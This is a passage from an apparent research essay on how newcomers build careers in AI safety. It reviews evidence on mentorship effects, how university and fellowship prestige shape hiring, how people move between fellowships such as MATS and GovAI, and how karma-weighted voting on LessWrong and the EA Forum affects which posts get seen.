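Newcomers are not yet well known, but they can benefit from the reputation of an established coauthor. A mentor or senior coauthor can also teach them how to do research, point them to a good problem, introduce them to employers, and explain what a particular journal or conference expects of a paper.

The benefit students get from a mentor is a Matthew effect in the strict sense if it comes mainly from the mentor's name, but not if it comes mainly from teaching. Alternatively, mentors may add very little and pick people who would have done well anyway.

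Most of the evidence comes from the natural sciences and mathematics, where mentoring usually lasts for years. An AI safety fellowship lasts a few months, so its effect may well be smaller.

### Telling the benefits apart

| What the mentor provides | What one would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Skill | Better work for decades, including on papers without the mentor |
| A good problem | Success on that topic, which fades when the person changes topic |
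| Visibility | More citations almost at once, even for older papers |
| Introductions | Jobs and invitations from people the mentor knows |
| A venue's unwritten rules | More acceptances at that venue, but not at others |

People who had good mentors could do good work for decades either because their mentors taught them well or because their mentors chose able people. Separating these explanations requires cases in which people gained or lost a mentor for reasons unrelated to their ability.

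### The chaperone effect

Scientists often ask whether you can publish in *Nature* if you have never published there. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, using 6.1 million papers from 386 journals. The chaperone effect is the advantage scientists have in publishing in a venue as senior author if they first published there as a junior author. Sekara and colleagues assumed that the last author listed on a paper was the senior author, as is usual in many sciences.

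The study classified each journal's last authors as new, established or chaperoned. F. J. Weissing counted as new when he was last author of a *Nature* paper in 1999, because he had not published there before. He was last author there again in 2007, now as an established author, and O. Leimar was one of his coauthors. Leimar was last author of a *Nature* paper a year later and counted as chaperoned, because he had already published there as a coauthor.

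Sekara and colleagues divided the number of chaperoned last authors by the number of new ones. They then shuffled the names on every paper, calculated the ratio again, and divided the real ratio by the shuffled one. Suppose a journal has 20 chaperoned last authors and 40 new ones, a ratio of 0.5. If shuffling gives 0.3, the chaperone effect is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. A value of 1 means the move from junior to last author is no more common than expected by chance.

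The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.91 in physics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine and 1.41 in biology. It was highest, at 1.68, for the multidisciplinary journals *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Even so, only about 10% to 20% of *Nature*'s last authors were chaperoned.

Some of the difference between fields must come from how authors order their names. Where juniors come first and seniors last, people who keep publishing in one journal will move from junior to last author there even if nobody teaches them anything. Shuffling the names removes this pattern, so the measure counts ordinary ageing as chaperoning. Mathematicians mostly list names alphabetically, which helps explain their low value. But author order can't easily explain why multidisciplinary journals have a higher value than any single field. They publish work from several of these fields, so their value would probably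 fall somewhere in the middle if author order were the cause.

The chance of becoming a last author in *Nature* also rose with the number of junior papers someone had published there, from 10% after one to nearly 20% after four. In *Physical Review D*, a specialist physics journal, the chance was 25% regardless of how many junior papers someone had. The rise at *Nature* could mean that people learn how to write for the journal, or that those with four *Nature* papers work in exceptionally strong laboratories.

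Sekara and colleagues found that *Nature* papers by new last authors received about half as many citations as those by chaperoned or established authors. They had expected the new authors' papers to be better, because those authors had been less likely to get in. If editors had made it harder for outsiders to publish, the outsiders' accepted papers should have been unusually good, so the result is some evidence against simple favouritism. It is not strong evidence, because citations depend partly on the author's status.

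A later study found a similar result without relying on author order. Siler, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals*, studied authors based in the United States who published in 347 economics journals or in the same three multidisciplinary ones. They treated the author who had published most in the journal as a paper's senior author. People's first papers as senior author in a journal drew fewer citations if they had never published in that journal with someone more senior. In economics, this gap was largest at the more prestigious journals.

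Siler and colleagues also found that each successive paper a person published in a journal, starting from their first there as senior author, attracted fewer citations. This fits badly with the idea that authors keep learning a journal's rules. Part of the decline may be a return to normal after good luck, because authors were more likely to publish in a journal again if their previous paper there had been a hit.

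Connections matter too. *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* (Neveu, Neveu and Ceruti, 2025) compares how much each author published in a *Nature*-family journal in the two years before it appointed a new editor and the two years after. The editor's former coauthors gained more than other authors did. The appointment didn't change their ability, so neither skill nor sorting explains this well. But the former coauthors may have started submitting more papers. Neveu and colleagues tried to allow for that, but the only public submission figures were for *Nature* itself.

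### One paper with a top scientist

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, asked whether even one joint paper with a top scientist makes a difference to a junior researcher's career. They followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who began publishing between 1980 and 1998. They defined top scientists as the most-cited 5% in a discipline in a given year. About 31% of the researchers had written with at least one top scientist in their first three years.

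Li and colleagues identified researchers who were in the top tenth of their peers for early papers, early citations or the prestige of their institution. Among those in the top tenth on none of these measures, 27.2% of people with a top early coauthor were top scientists by the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of the rest. Among those in the top tenth on all three, more than 75% became top scientists, and an early top coauthor made no difference. The benefit of having a top early coauthor was greatest for researchers at less prestigious institutions.

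The raw gap between 27.2% and 15.7% may reflect other differences between the two groups. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues paired researchers who had a top coauthor with researchers who didn't, matching them on their numbers of papers and citations after three years and on the prestige of their institutions. They restricted this test to people with ten or fewer early citations.

| Field | Pairs | Citations over 20 years, with top early coauthor | Without | Difference |
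|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 362 | 282 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 301 | 246 | 22% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 383 | 326 | 18% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 394 | 288 | 37% |

The gap remained when Li and colleagues left out papers from the first three years, so citations to one famous early paper don't fully explain it. Researchers with a top early coauthor also later wrote with 33% to 66% more top scientists, depending on the field. One collaboration seems to lead to others, as one would expect if mentors make introductions.

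When Li and colleagues adjusted for early papers, citations and institution, an early top coauthor multiplied the odds of becoming a top scientist by only 1.14 to 1.19. The higher figure would raise a 15.7% chance to about 18%, well short of 27.2%. The estimate averages over everyone, including people who would have succeeded anyway, so the benefit for the others may be larger. Still, much of the raw gap seems to reflect differences that were visible within three years.

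Differences that the data don't record could explain some of the rest. A professor choosing a student sees an interview, references and months of work in the laboratory, while Li and colleagues had two counts and an institution. They accept that top scientists may attract the best students and that they can't control for this. They still think the collaboration itself is the more likely cause, because the results were so consistent. But if top scientists are good at spotting talent, they are probably good at it in all four fields, which would make the results just as consistent.

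The sample also includes only people who published for at least 20 years, and nearly a quarter of them were in the top 5% of their discipline by then. If a top coauthor keeps some people in science who would otherwise have left, the figures don't include that benefit. Those people may even lower the average of the group with top coauthors. For someone trying to enter AI safety, whether they stay in the field at all may matter most.

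Other correlational studies have similar results and the same weakness. *Birth of prominent scientists* (Reyes Gonzalez, González Brambila and Veloso, 2018) found that Mexican physicists whose first papers were with a highly productive researcher were 2.5 times as likely to become stars. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) covers the 100 most prominent people in each of eight fields. Only 27% had written with another of the 100 in their field during their first five years, so most became prominent without such an early coauthor. Because the study selected people who had already succeeded, it can't show how many people with such coauthors failed.

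### When the professors were dismissed

In 1933 the Nazi government began to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. Within two years it had dismissed 18% of the country's mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen and Berlin five of thirteen, while many departments lost nobody. Most of the dismissed professors left the country and could no longer supervise their students.

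*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used these dismissals to measure how much good professors help PhD students. Strong students normally go to strong departments, so a simple comparison of departments would mix the professors' effect with differences between the students. But the government dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, regardless of how promising their students were. Waldinger followed the careers of 690 people who received mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938, and compared the change in students' results in departments that lost professors with the change in departments that didn't.

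Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often later researchers cited its professors' work. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and the chance of ever being cited by 16 points, from an average of 30%.

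Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis also harms students, whoever the supervisor was. The design partly separates this disruption from the effect of professor quality, because some departments lost their less productive professors. Aachen's technical university, for example, lost three of its seven professors, and the average quality of its staff rose. The study still assumes that the dismissals had no other effect on students' careers that varied with the quality of the professors who left.

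This is much better evidence of cause than matched pairs can provide, but it concerns whole departments. A student at Göttingen lost lecturers, examiners and possible referees as well as a supervisor. The supervisor probably mattered a good deal, since Times Higher Education reports that the dismissals did most harm to students whose supervisors were highly cited. The results also don't show which benefit the students lost. They may have learned less mathematics, or had nobody famous to write to a journal or a hiring committee for them.

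A related working paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same policy to study professors who remained in science departments. The quality of their local colleagues made no difference to their output, but the quality of their coauthors did. Its explanation is that young researchers depend on the people around them because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, a mentor in AI safety should matter most to someone new to research, and less to a machine-learning researcher who changes topic after ten years with an established network.

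Deaths provide another test because they also remove collaborators for reasons unrelated to the survivors' ability. Reyes Gonzalez and colleagues cite studies in which scientists' output fell by 8% to 18% after an eminent collaborator died. They also cite Oettl's finding that eminent scientists who are helpful have a 58% to 84% larger effect on their coauthors' output than those who are merely productive. So a newcomer choosing between mentors has reason to consider how helpful each one is, as well as how famous.

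### Mentors who later won prizes

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to hold the mentor's fame constant. Using data on 37,157 mentors and protégés, they grouped mentors who matched on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that students couldn't have known who would win, so mentors in the same group should have attracted equally able students.

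Protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Adjusting for other characteristics of mentors and protégés reduced the ratios to 2.1 and 1.4.

Both sets of protégés got their first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, which supports the claim that they were equally able. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés had the weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the others. They then overtook the others. If they had mainly gained visibility from their mentors, they should have been ahead from the start. The delay fits better with a skill that takes years to improve results, such as choosing important problems.

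The protégés may also have moved ahead because their mentors nominated them for prizes. Many of the mentors would have won their own prizes by then, and a prizewinner's nomination may influence the next committee. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same raw ratios for protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. Those students are unlikely to have chosen a mentor who was already about to win, but the mentor could still have nominated them later. Some of the causation may also run in the other direction, because a brilliant student may have helped do the work that won the mentor's prize.

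The most successful protégés had moved away from their mentor's topics and written only a small part of their work with the mentor. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers was associated with about 78% lower odds of winning a prize. Independence may help people do original work, or the most able people may be more likely to become independent.

Brian Uzzi, one of the study's authors, thinks mentors pass on mostly tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine published by his business school, this knowledge is best passed on in person, and Uzzi worried that remote work would weaken mentoring. If that is right, a fellow at MATS's offices in Berkeley or London should learn more from each hour with a mentor than a participant in SPAR, which is remote.

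The career stage at which someone is mentored may also matter. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a PhD supervisor and a postdoctoral mentor, and found that the postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success. This is mildly encouraging for fellowships, which many people take after a degree, although a postdoctoral position usually lasts for years.

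### Mentors in AI safety

The field has more people willing to mentor than places for their fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted about 223 fellows, but it expected to take 80 fellows. So money and places limited the number of fellows, along with any shortage of senior researchers.

MATS was also selective about the mentors. Twelve advisers from research groups, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated them out of ten, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged seven or more, along with some lower-rated ones to keep the research varied. The mentors then chose the fellows. MATS describes this as a chain of trust. This makes sensible use of expert knowledge, but it also lets the opinions of a dozen people affect which research topics give newcomers a way into the field.

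Fellows now share their mentors with fewer people. In winter 2023–24, 63 fellows shared about twenty mentors, roughly three fellows per mentor. For summer 2026, there is little more than one offer per planned mentor, though several mentors often share a stream.

Fellows and their mentors spend little time together by academic standards. In winter 2023–24, the typical fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten weeks. A PhD student may get that much in a term and then have several years more. Waldinger's results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, even though they are the best evidence that one exists. Li and colleagues studied people who had written as little as one paper with a top scientist, which is closer in scale to a fellowship, but their evidence of causation is weaker.

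In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most often helped to shape the fellow's project, and some assigned a topic or offered a list to choose from. A mentor who has helped to design a project will usually be an author of any resulting paper. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in AI safety, but a method from physics would work. *Taking census of physics* (2019) measures the share of newcomers to a subfield whose first paper there has a coauthor who has already published in it.

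Many fellows would not have had a mentor without the programme. When MATS asked the same cohort what they would otherwise have been doing, only eight expected to be doing alignment research under a mentor. Others mentioned independent research, coursework or technical jobs outside safety. These answers were guesses, but they suggest that rejected applicants often go without a mentor for a while rather than finding a less famous one.

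One mentor described one or two fellows as "hidden talents" held back by poor communication, which hints at how mentors help. A mentor's introduction would help such a fellow a lot, because employers would otherwise overlook their ability. The same introduction would be unfair to an equally good researcher who had never met a mentor.

No published study appears to compare the careers of fellows who had different mentors. The closest data are from winter 2023–24, when mentors rated how strongly their fellows cared about reducing the risks of AI. Mentors at the leading AI companies gave an average rating of 7.3 out of 10, while other mentors gave 8.0. Each mentor rated only their own fellows, so the gap could mean that the company mentors were stricter or that they had chosen different people. Any comparison of careers would face a similar problem, since mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33%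 of their applicants and looked for different things.

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of the programme's busiest mentors, has unintentionally created a better test. In late 2023, Nanda took 30 people into a training phase that ended with a two-week research sprint, then admitted ten of them to the main programme. People did the sprint in pairs, and Nanda admitted or rejected each pair together, so whether someone got in depended partly on their partner. All 30 had received some of the same teaching. If the ten later did much better than people who had narrowly missed out, the difference would come mainly from the extra weeks of mentoring, the joint papers and the association with Nanda. One round is far too small to show this, but Nanda has run the training phase more than once, and the results could be combined.

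## How far does the name of a university or fellowship decide who is hired?

An employer who has never heard of an applicant's mentor will probably still recognise the name of the applicant's university. The best evidence on how much that name affects hiring comes from academia, because universities list their staff publicly and nearly all professors have a doctorate that researchers can trace. Most of this evidence is American, and much of it covers computer science, the academic field closest to AI safety. Applying it to AI safety assumes that laboratories and fellowships treat a degree or an earlier fellowship much as a computer science department treats a doctorate.

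### How hiring produces a ranking

A hiring network represents each professor as an arrow from the university that trained them to the one that employs them. Researchers turn this network into a prestige ranking by finding the order of universities in which the fewest professors work at a university ranked above the one that trained them.

Suppose three universities have made twelve hires from one another. Four of A's graduates work at B and three at C. Three of B's work at C and one at A, and one of C's works at B. If the universities are ranked A, B, C, only two graduates work at a university ranked above their own. The ranking A, C, B has four such hires, and C, B, A has ten. A, B, C has the fewest of all six possible rankings, so A counts as the most prestigious.

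With hundreds of departments, many orders tie for the fewest hires from a lower-ranked department to a higher-ranked one. In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) therefore rank each department by its average position across the tied orders. These ranks agree fairly closely with those in U.S. News & World Report, although they use no opinion survey.

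In 2015, Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore applied the method to more than 16,000 professors of business, computer science and history in the United States and Canada. A quarter of universities had trained 71% to 86% of the professors, depending on the field, according to a Slate article that Clauset co-wrote (2015). *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) reports that 18 of 205 computer science departments had trained half of the field's professors, and that only 12% of professors worked at a department more prestigious than the one that trained them.

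Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, extended the work to 295,089 professors in every academic field. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford) had trained 13.8% of the professors with American doctorates, or about 11% of all professors, including those who trained abroad or have no doctorate. The share who worked at a higher-ranked university than the one where they trained ranged from 5% to 23% by field and was 13% in mathematics and computing. The 2015 study found a similar figure for computing using a different ranking method, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the method.

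Some of this hierarchy arises because a few universities train far more people than they can employ, so most of their graduates have to take jobs elsewhere, usually lower down. To allow for this, Wapman and colleagues shuffled the hires at random while keeping the number of people each university placed and hired the same. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones. Departments must therefore be responding to something associated with prestige, which could be the university's name or its graduates' ability.

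Even after hiring, professors from universities that produce few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in any given year. Less support or weaker research could explain this, but Wapman and colleagues say their data do not identify the cause.

### Merit or a name?

One way to test for a status effect is to check whether prestige predicts jobs among people with similar publication records. Way, Larremore and Clauset modeled how 2,659 computer scientists got their first faculty jobs. The gap in prestige between the department where a candidate trained and the one hiring improved the model's predictions most, followed by the number of papers the candidate had published. *Take me where I want to go* reviews older research on more than 200 male biochemists, which found that the prestige of their doctorates predicted the prestige of their first jobs regardless of what they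 had published. Their publications made no significant difference to the jobs they got.

The political scientist Henry Farrell read the 2015 study in the same way, arguing in *Academia is not a meritocracy* that differences in productivity can't explain such a skewed hierarchy. But a hiring committee also reads the papers, sees a talk and gets letters from people who know the candidate. Two candidates with five papers each may differ greatly in ways that a paper count doesn't measure.

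*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* also raises a statistical objection. When jobs are scarce, a small difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in how many people from each group are hired.

Suppose that ability follows a bell curve with the same spread at two universities, and that the average at the stronger one is half a standard deviation higher. If an employer accepts anyone above the weaker university's average, 50% of the weaker university's graduates qualify and 69% of the stronger university's do. If the employer accepts only people at least two standard deviations above the weaker university's average, the figures are 2.3% and 6.7%. At this higher bar, the stronger university's graduates are almost three times as likely to qualify, even though the employer ignores the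 university's name.

The objection is sound, but a small difference in averages would not produce a sixfold gap. If 1% of one university's graduates get jobs and 6% of another's do, the averages must be about 0.77 standard deviations apart. The typical student at the stronger university would then be better than 78% of students at the weaker one. Universities select their students, so a difference that large is possible.

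Fellowships that accept about one applicant in twenty are similarly selective. If many of their fellows came from a few universities, that alone would be poor evidence of favouritism.

### Where people trained and where they work

If prestigious universities mainly produce better researchers, their graduates should do better work wherever they end up. Way, Morgan and colleagues tested this in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), using data on 2,453 computer scientists in their first five years as professors. They paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments that differed in prestige, and people who had trained at similarly prestigious departments but worked at ones that differed. They matched both sets of pairs on characteristics such as age, gender and subfield, and matched the second set on output before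 the job as well.

| Difference within the pair | Extra papers over five years | Extra citations over five years |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious training, similar workplace | No significant difference | 301 |
| More prestigious workplace, similar training | 5.1 | 344 |

Researchers' output varied with where they worked, and their citations varied with both where they worked and where they earned their doctorate. If departments had hired weaker candidates because of a famous doctorate, those hires should have published less than their colleagues, but they did not. This is some evidence that hiring committees weren't badly overrating the university's name.

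It is weaker evidence that the training made no difference, because everyone in the data already had a faculty job. Someone from an obscure department may have needed exceptional ability to get the same job as a Stanford graduate. The two could then publish equally often even if Stanford's training had helped, which would be collider bias. An earlier paper from the same group, *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), did find that graduates of elite departments published more at the start of their faculty careers.

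The workplace effect might also reflect selection, if hiring committees noticed promise that publication records didn't show. Way and colleagues doubt this. People's output before hiring was only weakly related to where they got a job, and a difference of ten places in the ranking corresponded to 0.28 extra papers over five years. Prestigious departments also kept about the same share of their new professors as others did, so they weren't raising their average by dismissing the less productive. But Way and colleagues accept that letters or charisma could have predicted later success in ways they couldn't measure.

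Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, argue that a prestigious workplace mostly provides other people's labour. They studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. In fields where professors publish with their research groups, the top tenth of departments had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the bottom tenth.

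For each tenth higher in the prestige ranking, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with members of their group and 0.04 more without them. On these averages, papers with group members account for about 60% of the rise. Labour is therefore the largest part of the explanation, but it leaves more to be explained by other causes than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

They also followed 778 mid-career professors who changed universities. Those who moved to universities with more funded labour later had, on average, 0.9 more people in their groups than similar professors who moved to universities with less. This is better evidence than a comparison of professors who did not move, though a professor who plans to build a large group may seek out a university that will pay for one.

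Funding is similarly concentrated. Buckmire, Diaz Eaton and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying and Documenting Inequity in PhD-granting Mathematical Sciences Departments* that the most prestigious quarter of American mathematics departments received $119 million a year from the main federal funder of mathematics. The other three quarters shared $70 million, so the average prestigious department got about five times as much as the average department in the rest.

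*Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that, in six scientific fields, researchers at elite institutions published 8.5% more papers than others in their first 15 years but received 62.1% more citations. These are raw averages, so they don't separate the effect of better papers from the effect of a better-known institution.

*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that professors in the United States who had trained abroad wrote more papers than those who had trained in the country, including more of the most-cited 1%. Among professors in the same institution, field, rank and year, almost all of the lead in top papers disappeared, while nearly four fifths of the lead in total papers remained. Top papers are therefore closely tied to where people work,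 but an institution may produce more of them because it helps its staff or because it hires the best researchers.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, a senior AI safety researcher at a well-staffed laboratory should produce more than an equally able one working alone, which would be cumulative advantage. A newcomer may gain less. In the American data, students and postdocs at prestigious universities published hardly more than those elsewhere, and a fellow, like them, usually supplies labour to a mentor's project.

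### Whose ideas spread

Hiring also spreads ideas, because new professors bring their research topics with them. Morgan and colleagues traced five topics through 205 computer science departments. They counted 241 cases of a department taking up a topic for the first time, and in 88 of them the department had just hired someone who already worked on it. In 81% of those 88, the idea moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

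They compared these numbers with what would happen if paper titles were shuffled at random among the professors. Hiring explained more than chance for four topics, including quantum computing, but not for deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, where the share was 35% in the actual data and 34% in the shuffled data. They suggest that deep learning may have been popular enough to spread without hiring, but their data may also have missed some cases where hiring spread it.

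Morgan and colleagues then simulated how an idea might spread through the hiring network. Each department that adopted an idea had one chance to pass it along each of its links, and better ideas were more likely to be passed on. Ideas of equal quality spread further from prestigious departments, because those departments had placed graduates almost everywhere. This advantage was greatest for mediocre ideas. Very good ideas spread widely from most departments, though they rarely reached the whole network from the lowest-ranked ones.

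The simulation includes ways for ideas to spread other than hiring only as random jumps between departments. AI safety researchers post much of their work online, where anyone can read it the same day, so ideas in the field may depend less on hiring to spread. A prestigious workplace might still help the work get its first readers.

### A steep hierarchy from an equal start

A field could also develop a hierarchy of institutions even when none is better than the rest. Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021), in *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, simulated fields in which candidates differed only in where they had trained. At each step, a randomly chosen professor retired and that professor's department hired a replacement.

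In one of the two most realistic versions of the model, a university's chance of supplying the new professor was proportional to the number of professors it had already supplied to the field. This is close to Pólya's urn, except that retirements remove balls as hires add them. For a small share of hires, departments instead picked a university at random. Even when all universities started equal, the model produced a hierarchy about as steep as the real one.

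Lee and colleagues conclude that a modest preference for prestige is enough to reproduce the hiring data in their simulation. The preference is modest in that a university with twice the record is only twice as likely to supply the next professor. But departments had to apply it almost every time, since the simulation matched the data when about 0.7% of hires were random. With a stronger preference, where twice the record brought four times the chance, about 40% of hires could be random. No version matched the data when more than half of hires were random.

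The hierarchies were also stable. After enough hires to replace a whole generation of computer scientists, only 12% of the departments in the top fifth had risen from the fifth below.

These results show that prestige alone could produce the hierarchy, but not that it did. A simulation in which the most able students went to the top universities might fit just as well, for the same reason that an urn model and a model of fixed talent can produce identical records.

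AI safety is young enough to be near the beginning of such a process. If its employers favour alumni of whichever programmes have supplied the most people so far, a fellowship that happened to start early could keep its lead for a long time. But unlike the simulated fields, which stayed the same size, AI safety is growing quickly, and new employers may have different preferences.

### Do AI safety fellowships form a ladder?

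Nobody has mapped hiring in AI safety as thoroughly, but a 2026 dataset covers movement between fellowships, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows. All nine programmes in the dataset are advanced enough to lead directly to a job, and the table shows the five largest.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
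| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

About seven in eight fellows on these programmes list no earlier fellowship, which is good evidence that people can get in without one.

An earlier fellowship could still be a large advantage, depending on what share of applicants had one. If 12.4% of applicants also had an earlier fellowship, it made no difference to their chances. If only 4% did, those applicants were about 3.4 times as likely to get in as the others. The dataset has no information on applicants. Even a large advantage might reflect sorting, or what people learned in the first fellowship.

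Fellows of ERA, a research fellowship, seem to do another programme more often afterwards (17 people) than before (8), while MATS fellows more often did one before (33) than after (15). In academic hiring, the top institutions supply staff to the rest. Among fellowships the order may be reversed, since people tend to use one programme to reach a more selective one. The ERA numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance. The MATS difference is less likely to be, although some MATS fellows were still on the programme and had not had time to do another.

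The strongest links are between MATS and SPAR, and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 each. MATS also has nine links with AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and seven with ARENA. GovAI, which specialises in AI governance, has nine with the policy institute IAPS and seven with Talos Network, which focuses on job placement. These counts combine both directions. Technical and governance fellowships therefore form two loose groups. The governance group looks more tightly connected, since GovAI has the same link counts as MATS with about half as many profiles. However, the counts are rough. Only four IAPS fellows appear to have done any other fellowship, which is hard to reconcile with nine links to GovAI.

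The dataset of LinkedIn profiles probably covers a third to a half of all alumni. MATS, for example, has reported 446 alumni, about twice as many as the dataset includes. People who have left the field may no longer mention a fellowship, and some senior people may have removed it. Fellows are less likely to list small or unselective programmes, so the true share who had done an earlier programme is probably higher than 12.4%. A part-time SPAR project may have helped someone get into MATS but no longer appear on their profile.

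A quick classification of the same profiles, made partly with AI tools, suggests that around 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. If people who left the field are missing from the data, the real figure is lower. Neither this estimate nor the programmes' own alumni figures include a comparison with rejected applicants.

### Where AI safety staff studied

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic count of where safety staff at the leading laboratories and institutes studied. Staff pages and online profiles would supply much of the data, but the ranking method used for academic hiring would not work well on it. That method needs institutions that both train people and hire one another's graduates, and AI laboratories hire from universities but award no degrees.

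Counting where staff trained would show how concentrated the field is, but not why. If five universities had trained half of the staff, employers might be favouring famous names, or they might be hiring so selectively that modest differences in average ability between universities led to large differences in how many of their graduates were hired. Those universities might also produce most of the applicants.

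The laboratories could find out more from their own records, since many employers give applicants practical tests and later review the performance of those they hire. If people with degrees from famous universities were hired despite lower test scores and then did worse than their colleagues, the employer probably gave the name too much weight. If they did equally well, the name may have reflected something the test missed.

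## Do early votes shape reputations made on alignment forums?

Someone without a well-known degree, fellowship or mentor can still publish online, where other researchers may notice the work. AI safety researchers hold much of their public debate on three related forums. LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about clear reasoning and now has many posts about AI. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for established researchers. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety.

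Readers of these forums vote on posts, and a post's total, called karma, affects how many other people see it. If the first few votes depend partly on luck and later readers follow them, two equally good newcomers could end up with very different reputations. The best evidence comes from large news sites and an artificial music market. Applying it to AI safety assumes that a visible score sways researchers reading technical posts much as it sways other people.

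### How the forums count votes

Readers can give a post or comment a normal or strong vote, up or down. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, which is the sum of the karma on everything they have written on the forum. The table shows some of the weights listed on a page by the LessWrong user jimrandomh and others. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same weights.

| Voter's karma | Points for a normal vote | Points for a strong vote |
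|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Karma-weighted voting creates cumulative advantage because people whose posts did well get more say over which posts do well next. But the advantage grows slowly, since going from 1,000 to 100,000 karma only about doubles the weight of a strong vote and doesn't change the weight of a normal vote.

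Karma also affects a post's place on the front page. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives LessWrong's basic formula, which comes from the technology site Hacker News:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

The constants a and b control how fast posts sink. If, for example, a is 1.5 and b is two hours, a post with 20 karma scores 2.5 when it is two hours old and 0.31 when it is fourteen hours old. It would need 160 karma at fourteen hours to still score 2.5, so late votes do much less to keep a post in view. The EA Forum also sorts its front page by karma and recency.

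LessWrong has since given older posts another chance. Logged-in users now see a list called Enriched by default, with half its posts from the usual ranking and half from a recommendation engine. The engine has to take half of its choices from posts more than a year old, and only a fifth from the past month. However, it learns from what people click on, read and vote for, and its first version mostly recommended posts with clickbait titles. It could therefore pass over a good post with a dull title that readers had already missed.

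Two other features of LessWrong separate popularity from merit a little. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they want to see more like it. Users also reassess the previous year's posts in an annual review, when early scores matter less.

### Two equal posts

Suppose a newcomer with no karma and an established author with 10,000 karma publish equally good posts at the same time. Each post starts with an automatic vote from its author. Three readers with more than 1,000 karma then give both posts a normal upvote, adding six points to each. Eight other posts of the same age have 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 16 karma.

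| What happens | Newcomer's post | Established author's post |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' own votes are normal | 7 karma, 7th place | 8 karma, 6th place |
| Authors' own votes are strong | 7 karma, 7th place | 15 karma, 2nd place |
| Authors' own votes are normal, and a reader with 25,000 karma strongly upvotes the newcomer | 17 karma, 1st place | 8 karma, 7th place |

The established author's advantage is one point if authors' own votes are normal and eight points if they are strong. With strong votes, the post goes almost to the top before anyone else has shown a preference between the two. The last row shows that the same rules can also help a newcomer if just one influential reader comes across the post early. Either way, a post's position in the first few hours depends heavily on who happens to be reading.

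The example leaves out any effect of the author's name. A well-known author would probably also attract more early readers, for the same reasons that names affected which internet drafts engineers chose to read.

### What one random vote does

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned early votes to comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments got one upvote as soon as they appeared, some got one downvote, and the rest got neither.

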